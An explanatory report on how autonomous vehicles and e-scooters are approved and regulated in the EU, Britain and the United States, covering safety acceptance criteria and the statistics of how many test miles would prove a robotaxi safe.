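# Evidence and Enforcement: What Autonomous Vehicles and Light Mobility Devices Must Prove Before Deployment, and Why the Rules Are Often Not Enforced

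## Who decides that an autonomous vehicle may be used on the road?

An autonomous vehicle can drive itself, at least in some places and conditions, without a person watching over it. The best-known kind is the robotaxi, which carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. In some countries, a public authority must judge that a robotaxi is safe enough for the street before it takes its first passenger. In others, the manufacturer makes that judgment, or the authority and the manufacturer each make one at a different stage.

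For ordinary cars, one set of rules covers the vehicle, including its brakes, lamps and crash protection. Another covers drivers, who must show that they are physically fit, know the rules of the road and can handle a car. The International Transport Forum (2025), an intergovernmental body with 69 member countries, argues in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* that these two systems do not suit a vehicle driven by software. A driving test guarantees little about how a person will behave afterwards, but it works tolerably well because the licence holder is also responsible for the consequences. Software cannot pay a fine or go to prison, so lawmakers have to decide both what must be shown about it and who is responsible for what it does.

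Driverless metro trains date from the 1960s, but they run on tracks that tunnels or barriers keep clear of other people and vehicles. Road vehicles have to share the road with pedestrians, cyclists and old lorries. The rules and safety data are also most complete for road vehicles, so the following chapters deal mainly with them.

### What the system does, and where it works

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within stated limits, without human supervision. The term comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that SAE International, an engineers' association, wrote with the International Organization for Standardization. It sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0, the person does all the driving. At Level 1, the car helps with steering or speed, and at Level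 2 with both, while the person keeps watching the road and remains the driver. From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving while it is switched on, and the person may stop watching. At Level 3, someone must still be ready to take over when the system signals. At Level 4, this is unnecessary because the system can bring the car to a safe stop by itself. Level 5 systems can also do this, and they have no limits on place or conditions.

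The most important step for the law is from Level 2 to Level 3, where human supervision ends. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the standard, said in SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) that the committee wanted "a very bright line" there. She rejected the marketing term "Level 2-plus" because a feature that usually copes but needs a watchful human in case it fails is Level 2. The level depends on the feature's design, not on how people behave, so a driver who falls asleep while using a Level 2 feature is still the driver.

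Level 3 and Level 4 differ in who handles a breakdown. If a tyre bursts at Level 3, the person in the driver's seat feels the car pull to one side, takes the wheel and steers onto the shoulder. If a brake jams at Level 4, the system detects the drift, corrects it and stops the car without help from the passengers. Staff in an operations centre may still help a robotaxi. Wendling gives the example of a car that can pass a double-parked vehicle only by crossing a double yellow line. If someone in the centre steers it past with a joystick, that is remote driving, and the car counts as Level 3. If they send an instruction and the car carries out the manoeuvre, it is still Level 4.

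An automation level means little without the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an ADS is designed to work. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle limited to a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather has a much harder task. Evidence of safety also applies mainly to the ODD in which it was gathered, so a good record on dry motorways is weak evidence of safety in a city centre in the rain.

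The manufacturer chooses both the automation level and the operational design domain (ODD). SAE International's standard sets no requirements and does not assess how well a system performs, so "Level 4" in a brochure is the manufacturer's own description of the design. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, treats the level and ODD together as the developer's promise to the public. Whether anyone checks that promise before the car goes on the road depends on the law.

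### Product, operator and use

The law can act at three points. Product rules apply to the vehicle, usually before its sale. Operator rules apply to whoever runs it, through a permit or licence. Use rules, chiefly traffic law, apply to what happens on the road. An ordinary taxi meets all three: the car satisfies vehicle standards, the driver and often the cab firm hold licences, and the driver stops at red lights. In a robotaxi, the driving skill is in the product instead of the operator, so product rules that once needed to cover only the machine must now also cover driving or leave that to someone else.

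Suppose a firm has built a Level 4 robotaxi with two seats and no steering wheel or pedals. Its ODD is the streets of one city, day and night, except in snow.

In the European Union and Great Britain, a public authority must check a vehicle type against the rules before anyone may sell it, a process called type approval. *What is Vehicle Type Approval?*, from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, describes the steps. An independent technical service tests sample vehicles. The authority documents the specification and examines how the factory will keep later cars the same as the samples, and it issues no approval if those arrangements are missing. Once the type is approved, the manufacturer can produce it and supply each car with its own certificate of conformity, without sending every car for testing. An approval from one EU member state is valid in all the others.

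In Great Britain, our robotaxi will then need a separate authorisation under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that type approval covers technical standards, while authorisation covers whether the vehicle can drive safely and legally without a human. The authorisation specifies the locations and circumstances in which it applies, which in effect makes the ODD legally binding. It also names a company or person, the "authorised self-driving entity", that is responsible for how the vehicle drives throughout its life. The government is still consulting on the details.

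In the United States the firm would not ask anyone's approval for the design. Under self-certification, the manufacturer itself declares that the vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. According to the *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2016), published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a manufacturer must use "reasonable care" in certifying. NHTSA checks compliance afterwards by buying and testing vehicles, and in 2016 it said it tested more than 100 a year. A manufacturer that finds a breach must report it within five working days and remedy it, usually free of charge. If it refuses, the agency can order a recall and go to court to enforce the order.

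The American Automotive Policy Council, a carmakers' lobby, calls type approval "verify-but-trust" and the American system "trust-but verify". It says many carmakers find the American system stricter, because NHTSA can pick any new car for testing and a prudent maker therefore exceeds the requirements by a wide margin. The Council has an interest in this view, but it is plausible for brakes or seat belts, where maker and agency can run the same test. It is less convincing for our robotaxi. NHTSA (2020) restated its position that the official test procedures govern only the agency's own checks, and that a manufacturer need not design a car so that those tests can be run on it. A firm may therefore certify a car with no brake pedal even where the procedure calls for a foot on one.

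Zoox and Tesla recently dealt with this obstacle in different ways. Mint's *Tesla Cybercab under federal scrutiny as NHTSA questions certification* reports that in July 2026, before paid service began, NHTSA granted Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox an exemption for its car without a steering wheel. The law allows such exemptions for up to 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer each year. Tesla did not ask for an exemption and certified its two-seat Cybercab itself, so the company made the decision before paid service rather than a public body.

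A firm that wants to run a taxi service with an approved car also needs a permit. The permit is issued to the company, often for a particular area, and the issuing body can suspend it without affecting the approval of the vehicle type. In the United States, the states decide on these permits. California, for instance, requires one permit from its motor vehicle department to put driverless cars on the road and another from its utilities commission to carry paying passengers. The British scheme provides for a licensed operator to oversee journeys in which nobody on board is in charge, and to detect and respond to problems on the way. The same company may hold both the vehicle's authorisation and the operator's licence.

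Traffic law normally deals with an illegal turn by fining the driver, but a robotaxi has no driver. Britain will instead penalise the companies. The regulator will be able to issue fines and compliance notices, or to vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation or the licence. Companies that mislead the regulator about safety may face prosecution. Separate inspectors, modelled on those for air and rail accidents, will investigate causes without assigning blame. A later chapter covers the evidence each jurisdiction wants before deployment.

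### E-scooters, e-bikes and delivery robots

Light mobility devices are e-scooters, e-bikes, self-balancing vehicles and delivery robots, all lighter and slower than a moped or car. E-scooters, e-bikes and self-balancing vehicles carry a rider, while delivery robots are small wheeled machines that take food or parcels along the pavement, often with some remote help.

Product rules for these devices are less extensive. The EU requires type approval for two- and three-wheeled vehicles under Regulation 168/2013, which Great Britain adopted into its own law. But the regulation excludes vehicles without a seat, self-balancing vehicles, and e-bikes whose motors provide at most 250 watts and stop assisting at 25 km/h. For most of these, the maker declares conformity under general product law, much as an American carmaker does under vehicle law. The Vehicle Certification Agency notes that EU countries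 agreed this type of product law was not appropriate for road vehicles because it puts more of the duty on the manufacturer. It is a little odd, then, that such law covers e-scooters, which also travel on roads.

Operator rules hardly affect private e-bike owners, who in most places need no licence. They matter a good deal for companies that rent out scooters or run delivery robots, since many cities make them apply for a permit and limit their numbers. Regulation therefore depends mostly on use rules, which cover where and how fast people may ride, from what age, and where they may leave the device. A regulator can deal with a robotaxi company as one large firm, but the police face thousands of private scooter riders, most of whom they will never stop.

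### The enforcement gap

The enforcement gap is the difference between what a rule requires and what authorities detect and correct in practice. In Great Britain, for example, shops may sell private e-scooters, but the law allows only rental scooters in official trials on public roads. People still ride their own scooters there every day, with little chance of a penalty.

The gap can be harder to see for autonomous vehicles. Tesla began carrying passengers in Cybercabs in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the data behind Tesla's certificate and how far the company had relied on deciding that some standards did not apply (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The inquiry covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. In November, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Tesla had answered the agency's 21 questions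 and that the public version of the answers contained no information. Nobody has shown that the Cybercab breaks a standard, and it may well comply. If it does not, passengers have been riding in a non-compliant car while the agency was still collecting the documents it needed to find out.

### Too early or too late

Whoever decides risks deaths and injuries by releasing an unsafe vehicle too early, but waiting too long to release one that is safer than the drivers it replaces also leads to deaths that could have been prevented.

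The International Transport Forum cites a rate of one death per 74 million miles driven in the United States. At that rate, human drivers covering a billion miles a year would be involved in 13 or 14 deaths. If a robotaxi fleet could drive the same distance at half the risk, each year of delay would mean about seven more deaths, but if it drove at twice the risk, each year of service would mean 13 or 14 more. This calculation is rough, and a true comparison is harder because robotaxis keep to particular streets and speeds. Nobody has seen the fleet drive a billion miles before its release, so the decision has to rest on indirect evidence.

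Governments do weigh the harm of delaying deployment. In the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), the British government proposes to hold self-driving vehicles to the standard of careful and competent human drivers, partly because it expects a higher standard to delay deployment and its safety benefits. The International Transport Forum puts safety ahead of every other benefit, but that does not settle whether to wait, because the British argument is that waiting also reduces safety. The Forum more usefully asks whether autonomous vehicles are the best way to save those lives or only the fiftieth best. Lower speeds and separate lanes for cyclists may save them sooner and for less money, and a city that has neglected these measures has a weaker claim that deployment is urgent.

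The two errors also look different to a regulator. If a robotaxi kills someone, the victim is identified and there will be an inquiry, whereas a death that occurs because a safer vehicle arrived a year late is only counted in the annual road figures. This may push officials towards caution, while a company with a fleet ready to earn money has an incentive to move faster. There is also a question of fairness between generations, because a new fleet may do worse than human drivers at first and better later, so that today's road users bear a risk for the benefit of future ones. The Forum doubts that the public would readily accept such a trade, and it regards the question of how safe is safe enough as unsettled.

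## How safe must the vehicle be?

Test results can show that a vehicle is safe enough only after someone has decided what "safe enough" means. Engineers call this standard an acceptance criterion, the level of risk or performance that a system must meet before release. Most of the five main candidates compare the vehicle with human drivers, but they differ in which drivers they use for the comparison and in whether fewer passenger deaths can offset more pedestrian deaths.

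### Absence of unreasonable risk

Under this first standard, the risk that remains after a manufacturer has taken all its safety measures must be no higher than society accepts. The UN's new rules for automated driving use this standard. UN News (2026) reported in June that manufacturers must show that their automated driving systems pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, the text contains no single "bright-line" measure of performance.

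The standard is hard to apply because nobody has measured what risk society accepts. The EU's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers type approval of the ADS in fully automated vehicles, defines risk as unreasonable if its overall level for occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A vehicle that is as dangerous as its human-driven equivalent would therefore meet this standard.

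A fleet with a good record and one known fault is hard to judge. LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* reports that California barred Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from the state's motorways in November 2026 after three of the company's cars drove into a construction zone. Waymo had recalled 3,900 cars in June over software that could take them into closed construction zones. The company claims 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. If that is right, the fleet could well satisfy the EU's definition, which considers only overall risk. But the risk is hard to call reasonable in the everyday sense when the company had known of a similar fault for five months.

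### Lower total risk, or at least as good overall

Positive risk balance means that the vehicle must cause less total harm than human driving. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) defines it as causing fewer injuries and deaths than a state-of-the-art human-driven vehicle. This is a demanding comparison, because a new car with automatic emergency braking is safer than the average car on the road.

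GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("at least as good overall"), comes from railway engineering and compares a new system with the existing one. Taken literally, the phrase means the new system need only be as safe as the old one, although Op den Camp and de Gelder say the new system must be safer.

Both criteria depend on a total, which engineers can estimate by dividing driving into scenarios:

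Total risk is the sum, over all scenarios, of how often each scenario occurs multiplied by the probability of a crash in it and by the severity of that crash.

Because everything goes into one sum, fewer rear-end collisions can cancel out more collisions with cyclists.

The choice of comparison can also determine whether a vehicle is judged safe enough. Suppose a city replaces a bus route with driverless minibuses that crash half as often as private cars. Bus passengers are already much safer than car passengers, so the minibuses may be less safe than the buses they replace. A developer that compares the minibuses with cars will report a positive risk balance, even though they could fail GAMAB.

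### The EU's figure

The main text of the EU regulation lets manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria, but they must take into account accident data where available, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the art. A footnote to the second annex gives an "indicative" example of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. The footnote allows other metrics if the manufacturer can show that they lead to an absence of unreasonable risk.

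The figure is still in place. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026, mainly to prepare for approving unlimited numbers of self-parking vehicles, but did not change the second annex.

Comparing the figure with road statistics requires assuming a speed. At *v* miles per hour, 100 million miles take 100,000,000 ÷ *v* hours, and multiplying by 10⁻⁷ gives 10 ÷ *v* deaths. At 30 mph that is 0.33 deaths per 100 million miles. NHTSA estimated about 1.2 for all American roads in 2024, and its early figures for 2025 were nearer 1.1. At 30 mph, the EU figure is therefore between a quarter and a third of the American rate, so a vehicle that only matched the American average would not meet it. The comparison is rough because the American rate includes fast rural roads, motorcycles and drunk drivers, and the EU figure comes from European roads, which are safer.

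A rate per hour also favours slow vehicles. At 20 mph the same figure allows 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, three times the 0.17 it allows at 60 mph. It is unclear from the footnote whether "hours of operation" include time spent waiting at the kerb. If they do, a company could lower its rate without making anyone safer.

### As far as reasonably practicable

British workplace safety law requires employers to reduce a risk until the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If this test applied to vehicles, a developer whose vehicle was already safer than a human driver would still have to reduce the risk until it reached that point.

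Suppose a fleet of 10,000 robotaxis already has a third of the death rate of human drivers, and adding a £500 sensor to each car would prevent one death a year for five years. The sensors would cost £5 million, or £1 million for each life saved. British transport planners value a prevented death at more than £2 million, so a cost-benefit test would require the company to fit them. Positive risk balance would not, because the fleet is already safer than human drivers.

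A test that weighs only cost and benefit would pass a vehicle that is still more dangerous than a human driver, provided its maker had done everything practicable to reduce the risk. For this reason, British safety regulators usually combine the test with an upper limit, above which they will not tolerate a risk whatever it costs to reduce.

### The competent and careful human driver

The UN and British rules use a benchmark driver who is better than average, because the benchmark excludes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. About 30% of American road deaths involve a drunk driver, so if human drivers as a whole are involved in 12 deaths per billion miles, sober drivers account for only eight or nine of them while driving nearly all of those miles. A robotaxi that is 10% safer than average would be involved in about 11 deaths over the same distance, making it more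 dangerous for a passenger who would otherwise have driven sober.

Britain's Law Commissions, the official bodies that review the law, consulted on this benchmark and two others: being as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and being safer than the average driver. Opinions were divided, and the chapter on the subject in their report includes a section headed "All three standards too low". The Commissions left the choice to ministers.

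A description of a good driver does not give a pass mark, and Op den Camp and de Gelder regard turning it into quantities as an open research question. They cite a method by Tejada and colleagues in which expert assessors ride with human drivers and record how well each one drives, and researchers then express acceptable driving as formulas. So far Tejada and colleagues have tried it only for keeping a distance from the car ahead on a motorway. For automated lane-keeping systems, the Dutch approval authority, RDW, is instead considering as its benchmark a human driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

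In May 2026 the UK proposed a change to the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) from UNECE, the UN body that writes international vehicle regulations. The document explains the new UN rules. Under the proposal, manufacturers would explain how they apply the benchmark, taking account of national differences, and could apply it in more than one way. One way is to compare the ADS with a reference driver, which is a model or dataset representing how a good driver performs, and check that the ADS does at least as well. Another is to list how a good driver behaves and check whether the ADS behaves that way. A later draft of the document adds that neither approach is presumed better and that a manufacturer may combine them. UNECE's working party planned to refine the guidance for its September 2026 session, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on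 Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

The choice can change whether an ADS passes. Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van, 15 metres in front of a car travelling at 30 mph. A driver who needs one second to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, hits the child at about 28 mph. An ADS that reacts in a quarter of a second hits the child at about 9 mph, a much better result than the reference driver's from the same starting speed. It would also meet the EU's rule for pedestrians who emerge from behind an obstacle, which requires the ADS to cut its impact speed by at least 20 km/h (12 mph). But a careful driver passing a row of parked vans near a school would have slowed to 20 mph, and from that speed even the one-second driver stops just in time. An assessor who looks at behaviour would fail the ADS for driving too fast before the child appeared.

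If manufacturers choose the method, some will choose the one their vehicle passes. Requiring them to explain the choice guards against this only if the authority can reject the explanation.

### The draft British principles

Britain has taken the behavioural route. In *Automated vehicles*, the government proposed ten principles, which the transport secretary will use when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle and when assessing the whole fleet each year. In short, self-driving vehicles should:

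1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code;
2. stay under control at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards;
4. adapt to the road and the weather;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group;
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk;
8. interact safely with the emergency services;
9. drive themselves only within their design limits;
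10. take account of the territory where they operate.

Under the tenth principle, any comparison with human drivers must use similar places and circumstances. It must also represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, so a company cannot improve its result by including drunk drivers.

The government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and decided against it. Early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results, police records are unreliable in some areas, and collision figures will not exist on the day of authorisation. These are good reasons not to make a number the only test, but the government could still publish one for the annual review, when some of the data will exist.

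The consultation closed on 9 September, as announced in the UK government's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), and the government has not yet published a response. According to *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, a statement from the technology trade body techUK, the department still had to analyse the replies, and Parliament must approve the final text. The law firm CMS expects the full British scheme in the second half of 2027.

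TechUK supports the benchmark and the choice to specify behaviours rather than numbers, and wants the government to apply the principles "flexibly". The lawyers Clinch and Chamberlayne want stricter wording. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, they object that a vehicle need only "seek to" minimise risk, and that being "considerate around" cyclists and pedestrians sounds weaker than driving carefully and competently. They also want the principles to cover riders of e-scooters and similar devices.

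### Fewer deaths overall, more on foot

The criteria differ most clearly when a vehicle is safer overall but more dangerous to one group. Suppose that over a billion miles in one city, human drivers would be involved in the deaths of eight people in vehicles and four pedestrians. A robotaxi fleet rarely collides with other cars but is poor at detecting people in dark clothing at night. Over the same distance, it would be involved in the deaths of three people in vehicles and six pedestrians. Total deaths fall from 12 to nine, but pedestrian deaths rise by half. Assume that these are the true long-run rates, not the result of chance, and that the fleet averages 30 mph.

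| Target | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Pass | Nine deaths are fewer than 12 |
| At least as good overall (GAMAB) | Pass | Only the total counts |
| EU definition of unreasonable risk | Pass | Overall risk has not increased |
| EU indicative figure | Miss, but not binding | It would allow about three deaths |
| Reasonably practicable | Depends | Fail if better night sensors or lower speeds would solve the problem at a proportionate cost |
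| Competent and careful driver | Depends | Fail if such a driver would have seen the pedestrians |
| Draft British principle 6 | Probably fail | Risk to one group rises by half, but "disproportionate" has no definition |

The EU figure does not protect pedestrians here, because a fleet with three deaths would meet it even if all three were pedestrians. The European Commission also included a rule that the ADS must not prioritize the lives of people inside the vehicle over those of people outside. A car that swerved into a pedestrian to save its passenger would break that rule, but the rule hardly applies to a car that fails to detect the pedestrian.

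The pedestrians in this example carry extra risk so that other people can travel more safely. They did not agree to it and may never ride in a robotaxi. But banning any increase in risk for any group would go too far, because it would block a fleet that cut total deaths from 12 to one if the risk to some small group, such as horse riders, rose very slightly. The British wording avoids this problem, but until the government says how large an increase is disproportionate, each company can set its own threshold.

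### Slightly better than average, and released now

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, made the best-known case for early release in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They modelled hundreds of possible futures and compared releasing vehicles when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all the futures, and in some the difference reached hundreds of thousands over several decades. Vehicles take many years to spread, so releasing them earlier means more are in use by the time they become much safer.

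In the first years the gain is smaller and less certain. Suppose a fleet drives ten billion miles a year, a distance over which human drivers would be involved in 120 deaths. If the fleet is 10% safer than human drivers, it prevents 12 deaths a year, so delaying its release by five years would lead to 60 more deaths. If the developer has misjudged and the fleet is 10% more dangerous, releasing it would lead to 60 more deaths over the same five years. Telling those two fleets apart before release would take far more driving than any test programme provides, as the next chapter explains.

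Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) that a better overall safety record is not enough. He objects to risk transfer, as in the pedestrian example, and to negligence. A driver who runs a red light and kills someone cannot use 20 years of careful driving as a defense in court. Koopman argues that a company likewise should not be able to excuse a death caused by its vehicle's negligent driving by pointing to lives saved elsewhere. He developed this position with the law professor William Widen in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024).

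The negligence objection is a weaker reason for delay. Courts can hold a company liable for a negligent crash without keeping its whole fleet off the road, and the people human drivers kill in the meantime are victims too. The risk transfer objection is harder to answer, because compensation after a crash does not help pedestrians whose risk remains higher every night.

Koopman and others also worry about public trust. After a Waymo car and a motorbike collided on the Old Kent Road in London in June 2026, the journalist James O'Malley (2026) wrote in a blog post on robotaxis and congestion that many people treated a photograph of the scene as conclusive proof that such cars are dangerous. Early release saves lives only while the vehicles stay in service, so a ban prompted by a few such crashes could lead to more deaths than waiting several years to release them. The British consultation cites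 a survey by the research group DG Cities, which found that a standard above the careful and competent driver could significantly increase public support. Ministers still chose the lower standard to avoid delay, but that choice could itself cause delay if a poor early record turns people against the vehicles.

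## How many miles of driving would prove it?

Checking a vehicle against any of these criteria by counting deaths takes a great many miles, because deaths are rare. American drivers as a group travel more than 90 million miles for each death, so a test fleet can drive for years without one and still be more dangerous than the people it would replace.

### Miles without a death

Suppose a vehicle has fatal crashes at an average rate of *r* per mile. The chance that it completes one mile without a fatal crash is 1 − *r*, and the chance that it completes *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. When *r* is very small, this is almost exactly exp(−*rn*).

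Now suppose the vehicle is exactly as dangerous as the limit allows. An assessor who wants confidence *C* needs a trial so long that such a vehicle would finish it without a death with a probability of only 1 − *C*:

exp(−*rn*) = 1 − *C*, so *n* = −ln(1 − *C*) ÷ *r*

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3.0, so the vehicle must drive 3.0 ÷ *r* miles without a death, where *r* is the death rate per mile. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the American rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 272 million miles. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. That would raise the distance to 294 million miles, but the rate is usually lower in the first half of a year than in the second, so 1.10 is the safer figure.

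A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need more than 12 years to drive 272 million miles. A fleet of 3,900 cars, the number Waymo recalled in June, could do it in about four months at the same pace, but the company would have deployed the cars before it had the evidence.

The required mileage depends heavily on the chosen confidence level. At 67% the trial shrinks to about 101 million miles, and at 99% it grows to 419 million. At 95%, a vehicle exactly as dangerous as the average human driver would still pass one trial in 20. The same formula appears in ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise when a system has no faulty parts but its design cannot cope with a situation. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards More Efficient Quantitative Safety Validation of Residual Risk for Assisted and Automated Driving* that the standard uses 67%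 confidence in its worked example and sets no minimum.

A stricter target also requires a longer trial. To show that a vehicle meets the EU's indicative figure of one death in ten million hours, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death, or 900 million miles at 30 mph.

The formula assumes that crashes are independent and that risk grows in proportion to distance. Cars that run the same software may not fit the first assumption, because they share the same faults, and one bad update could cause several crashes in a week. The formula also counts a crash that kills three people as one event, so the right benchmark is the rate of fatal crashes. That rate is slightly lower than the rate of deaths, which makes the trial slightly longer.

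### If someone dies during the trial

A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would average three deaths in 272 million miles. A fleet twice as safe would average one and a half, and would have only a 22% chance of passing a test that allows no deaths over that distance. Even a fleet ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time.

A company can instead plan a trial that allows one death. The chance of at most one death is exp(−*rn*) × (1 + *rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* reaches about 4.7. The trial then takes about 4.7 ÷ *r* miles, or 431 million. Allowing two deaths raises that to 572 million. The fleet that is twice as safe has a better but still poor chance of passing, 31% in the one-death trial and 39% in the two-death trial.

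Before the test starts, the company has to choose how many deaths it will allow. Suppose it plans for none, has one, and then extends the test to 431 million miles as if it had always meant to allow one. A fleet no safer than human drivers now has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. With enough extensions, the 95% confidence level means very little. Betschinske and colleagues explain that under the method in ISO 21448, if a vehicle fails, its developer must modify it, depending on how severe the event could have been, and start a new trial.

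A sequential test avoids the restart. The statistician Abraham Wald designed it in the 1940s so that a tester can check the results continuously and stop as soon as they cross a boundary fixed in advance. It reduces the required distance mainly when some events occur. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, at 99% confidence, the minimum distance for Wald's test can be shorter than the zero-event trial's only if the tester accepts a more than 90% chance of rejecting a vehicle that is good enough.

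### Kalra and Paddock's three questions

Most arguments about test mileage go back to *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock. They used the American rates for 2013 (1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles) to calculate the miles needed to answer three questions with 95% confidence.

| Question | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
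|---|---|---|---|
| Is the rate no higher than for human drivers, if the trial has no events? | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| What is the vehicle's rate, to within 20%? | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Is the rate lower than for human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower? | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The top row uses the zero-event formula. The 8.8 billion miles in the middle row come from the margin of error on a fleet's death rate. If a fleet has *x* deaths, that margin is about 1.96 ÷ √*x* of the rate, so estimating the rate to within 20% requires 96 deaths. A fleet as safe as human drivers has to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number.

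Demonstrating a 20% improvement takes 11 billion miles because a shorter trial would too often miss it. Over five billion miles, human drivers would have about 54 deaths and the safer fleet about 43. Chance typically moves a count of 43 up or down by its square root, about 6.6. For 95% confidence, the fleet's count must be at least 1.645 times that amount below 54, which is about 43. Since that is also the fleet's expected count, it would fail the test half the time. Statisticians call the probability of detecting a real improvement the power of the test, which here is 50%. At 11 billion miles, the expected counts are 124 and 99, chance typically moves the fleet's count by about 10, and the power rises to 80%.

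The required mileage grows quickly as the safety improvement shrinks. Kalra and Paddock calculate that showing a fleet is 5% safer than human drivers would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving for 100 cars. The last chapter described two hypothetical fleets, one 10% safer than human drivers and the other 10% more dangerous. By the same formula, telling them apart would take about 13 billion miles. The fleet in that example drives ten billion miles a year in full service, so its owner would need more than a year of carrying the public to learn which kind it had.

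A regulator could ask for less evidence by using a non-inferiority test, which Kalra and Paddock mention. This test only has to show that the vehicle is not worse than human drivers by more than a small margin. With a margin of 10% and a fleet that is truly 20% safer, the formula gives about five billion miles at today's rate. That is less than half the distance needed to prove the improvement, but still far beyond any test programme.

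These figures are optimistic in one respect, because they are based on a fixed, known human death rate. That rate was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, 1.09 in 2013 and 1.38 in 2021. By 2025 it was a fifth lower than in 2021, so a company that began a trial against the 2021 rate and finished in 2025 would have faced a stricter target by the end. Including motorcyclists also raises the human rate, since they die at about 20 times the overall rate. Leaving them out would make the target stricter and the trial longer.

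Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and also need other methods, along with pilot schemes before widespread use and rules that change as evidence arrives. Their conclusion holds for evidence before release but is weaker for evidence afterwards, because they assumed a fleet of 100 cars, more than any company had in 2016. California requires a minimum amount of test driving before deployment, but no minimum that a company could reach by then would reveal much about deaths. Engineers writing new standards seem to accept this. According to Betschinske and colleagues, a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving, suggests about as much road testing for a Level 3 system as for a good Level 2 system, although a calculation like the one above would require far more.

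### Counting injuries and crashes instead

The distance required is proportional to 1 ÷ *r*. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the distance in the top row of the table falls from 275 million miles for deaths to 3.9 million for injuries, which a hundred cars could drive in two months.

Measuring injuries takes fewer miles than measuring deaths. Estimating deaths from injuries, however, requires an assumption about how often an injury crash is fatal. For human drivers, there is about one death for every 70 reported injuries, but that ratio partly reflects drunk driving, speeding on rural roads and people not wearing seat belts. Robotaxis crash in other ways. Suppose a fleet halves the injury rate by avoiding low-speed bumps at junctions, but misses more pedestrians in dark clothing than human drivers do and kills just as many people overall. An assessor who applied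 the human ratio would report half as many deaths as actually occur.

ISO 21448 contains a more careful version of this step. The assessor divides the acceptable rate of harm by the probability that someone is exposed when a fault occurs, the probability that nobody can then control the situation, and the probability that the outcome is severe. If a car brakes for no reason, for example, it causes harm only if another vehicle is close behind, the driver behind fails to stop, and the collision is bad enough to injure someone. If those probabilities are one in ten, one in five and one in 20, only one unnecessary stop in 1,000 causes harm. The acceptable rate of unnecessary stops is therefore 1,000 times the acceptable rate of harm, and the trial needs a thousandth of the miles.

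All of this depends on the three probabilities being right for the vehicle under test. An automated car partly determines its own exposure by choosing its speed, lane and distance from other traffic, so an assessor cannot simply copy the numbers from another system. The assessor must also add up every kind of fault that can lead to the same harm, and the total will be too low if one is missed. Combining estimates also adds uncertainty. Betschinske and colleagues describe a related method that multiplies two estimates, and if each has 97.5% confidence, the result has only 95%.

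That related method multiplies how often a dangerous situation arises by how often the system fails in it. On the road, it may not reduce the miles needed. Suppose a car meets a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van once every 10,000 miles, and its maker can accept one such collision in 100 million miles. The car may then fail in one encounter out of 10,000, and showing this takes 30,000 encounters without a failure. That requires 300 million miles of driving, the same as a direct trial. The method reduces the driving only if the developer can collect encounters faster than they occur in ordinary driving, for instance from old recordings, test tracks or simulation, which the next chapter covers.

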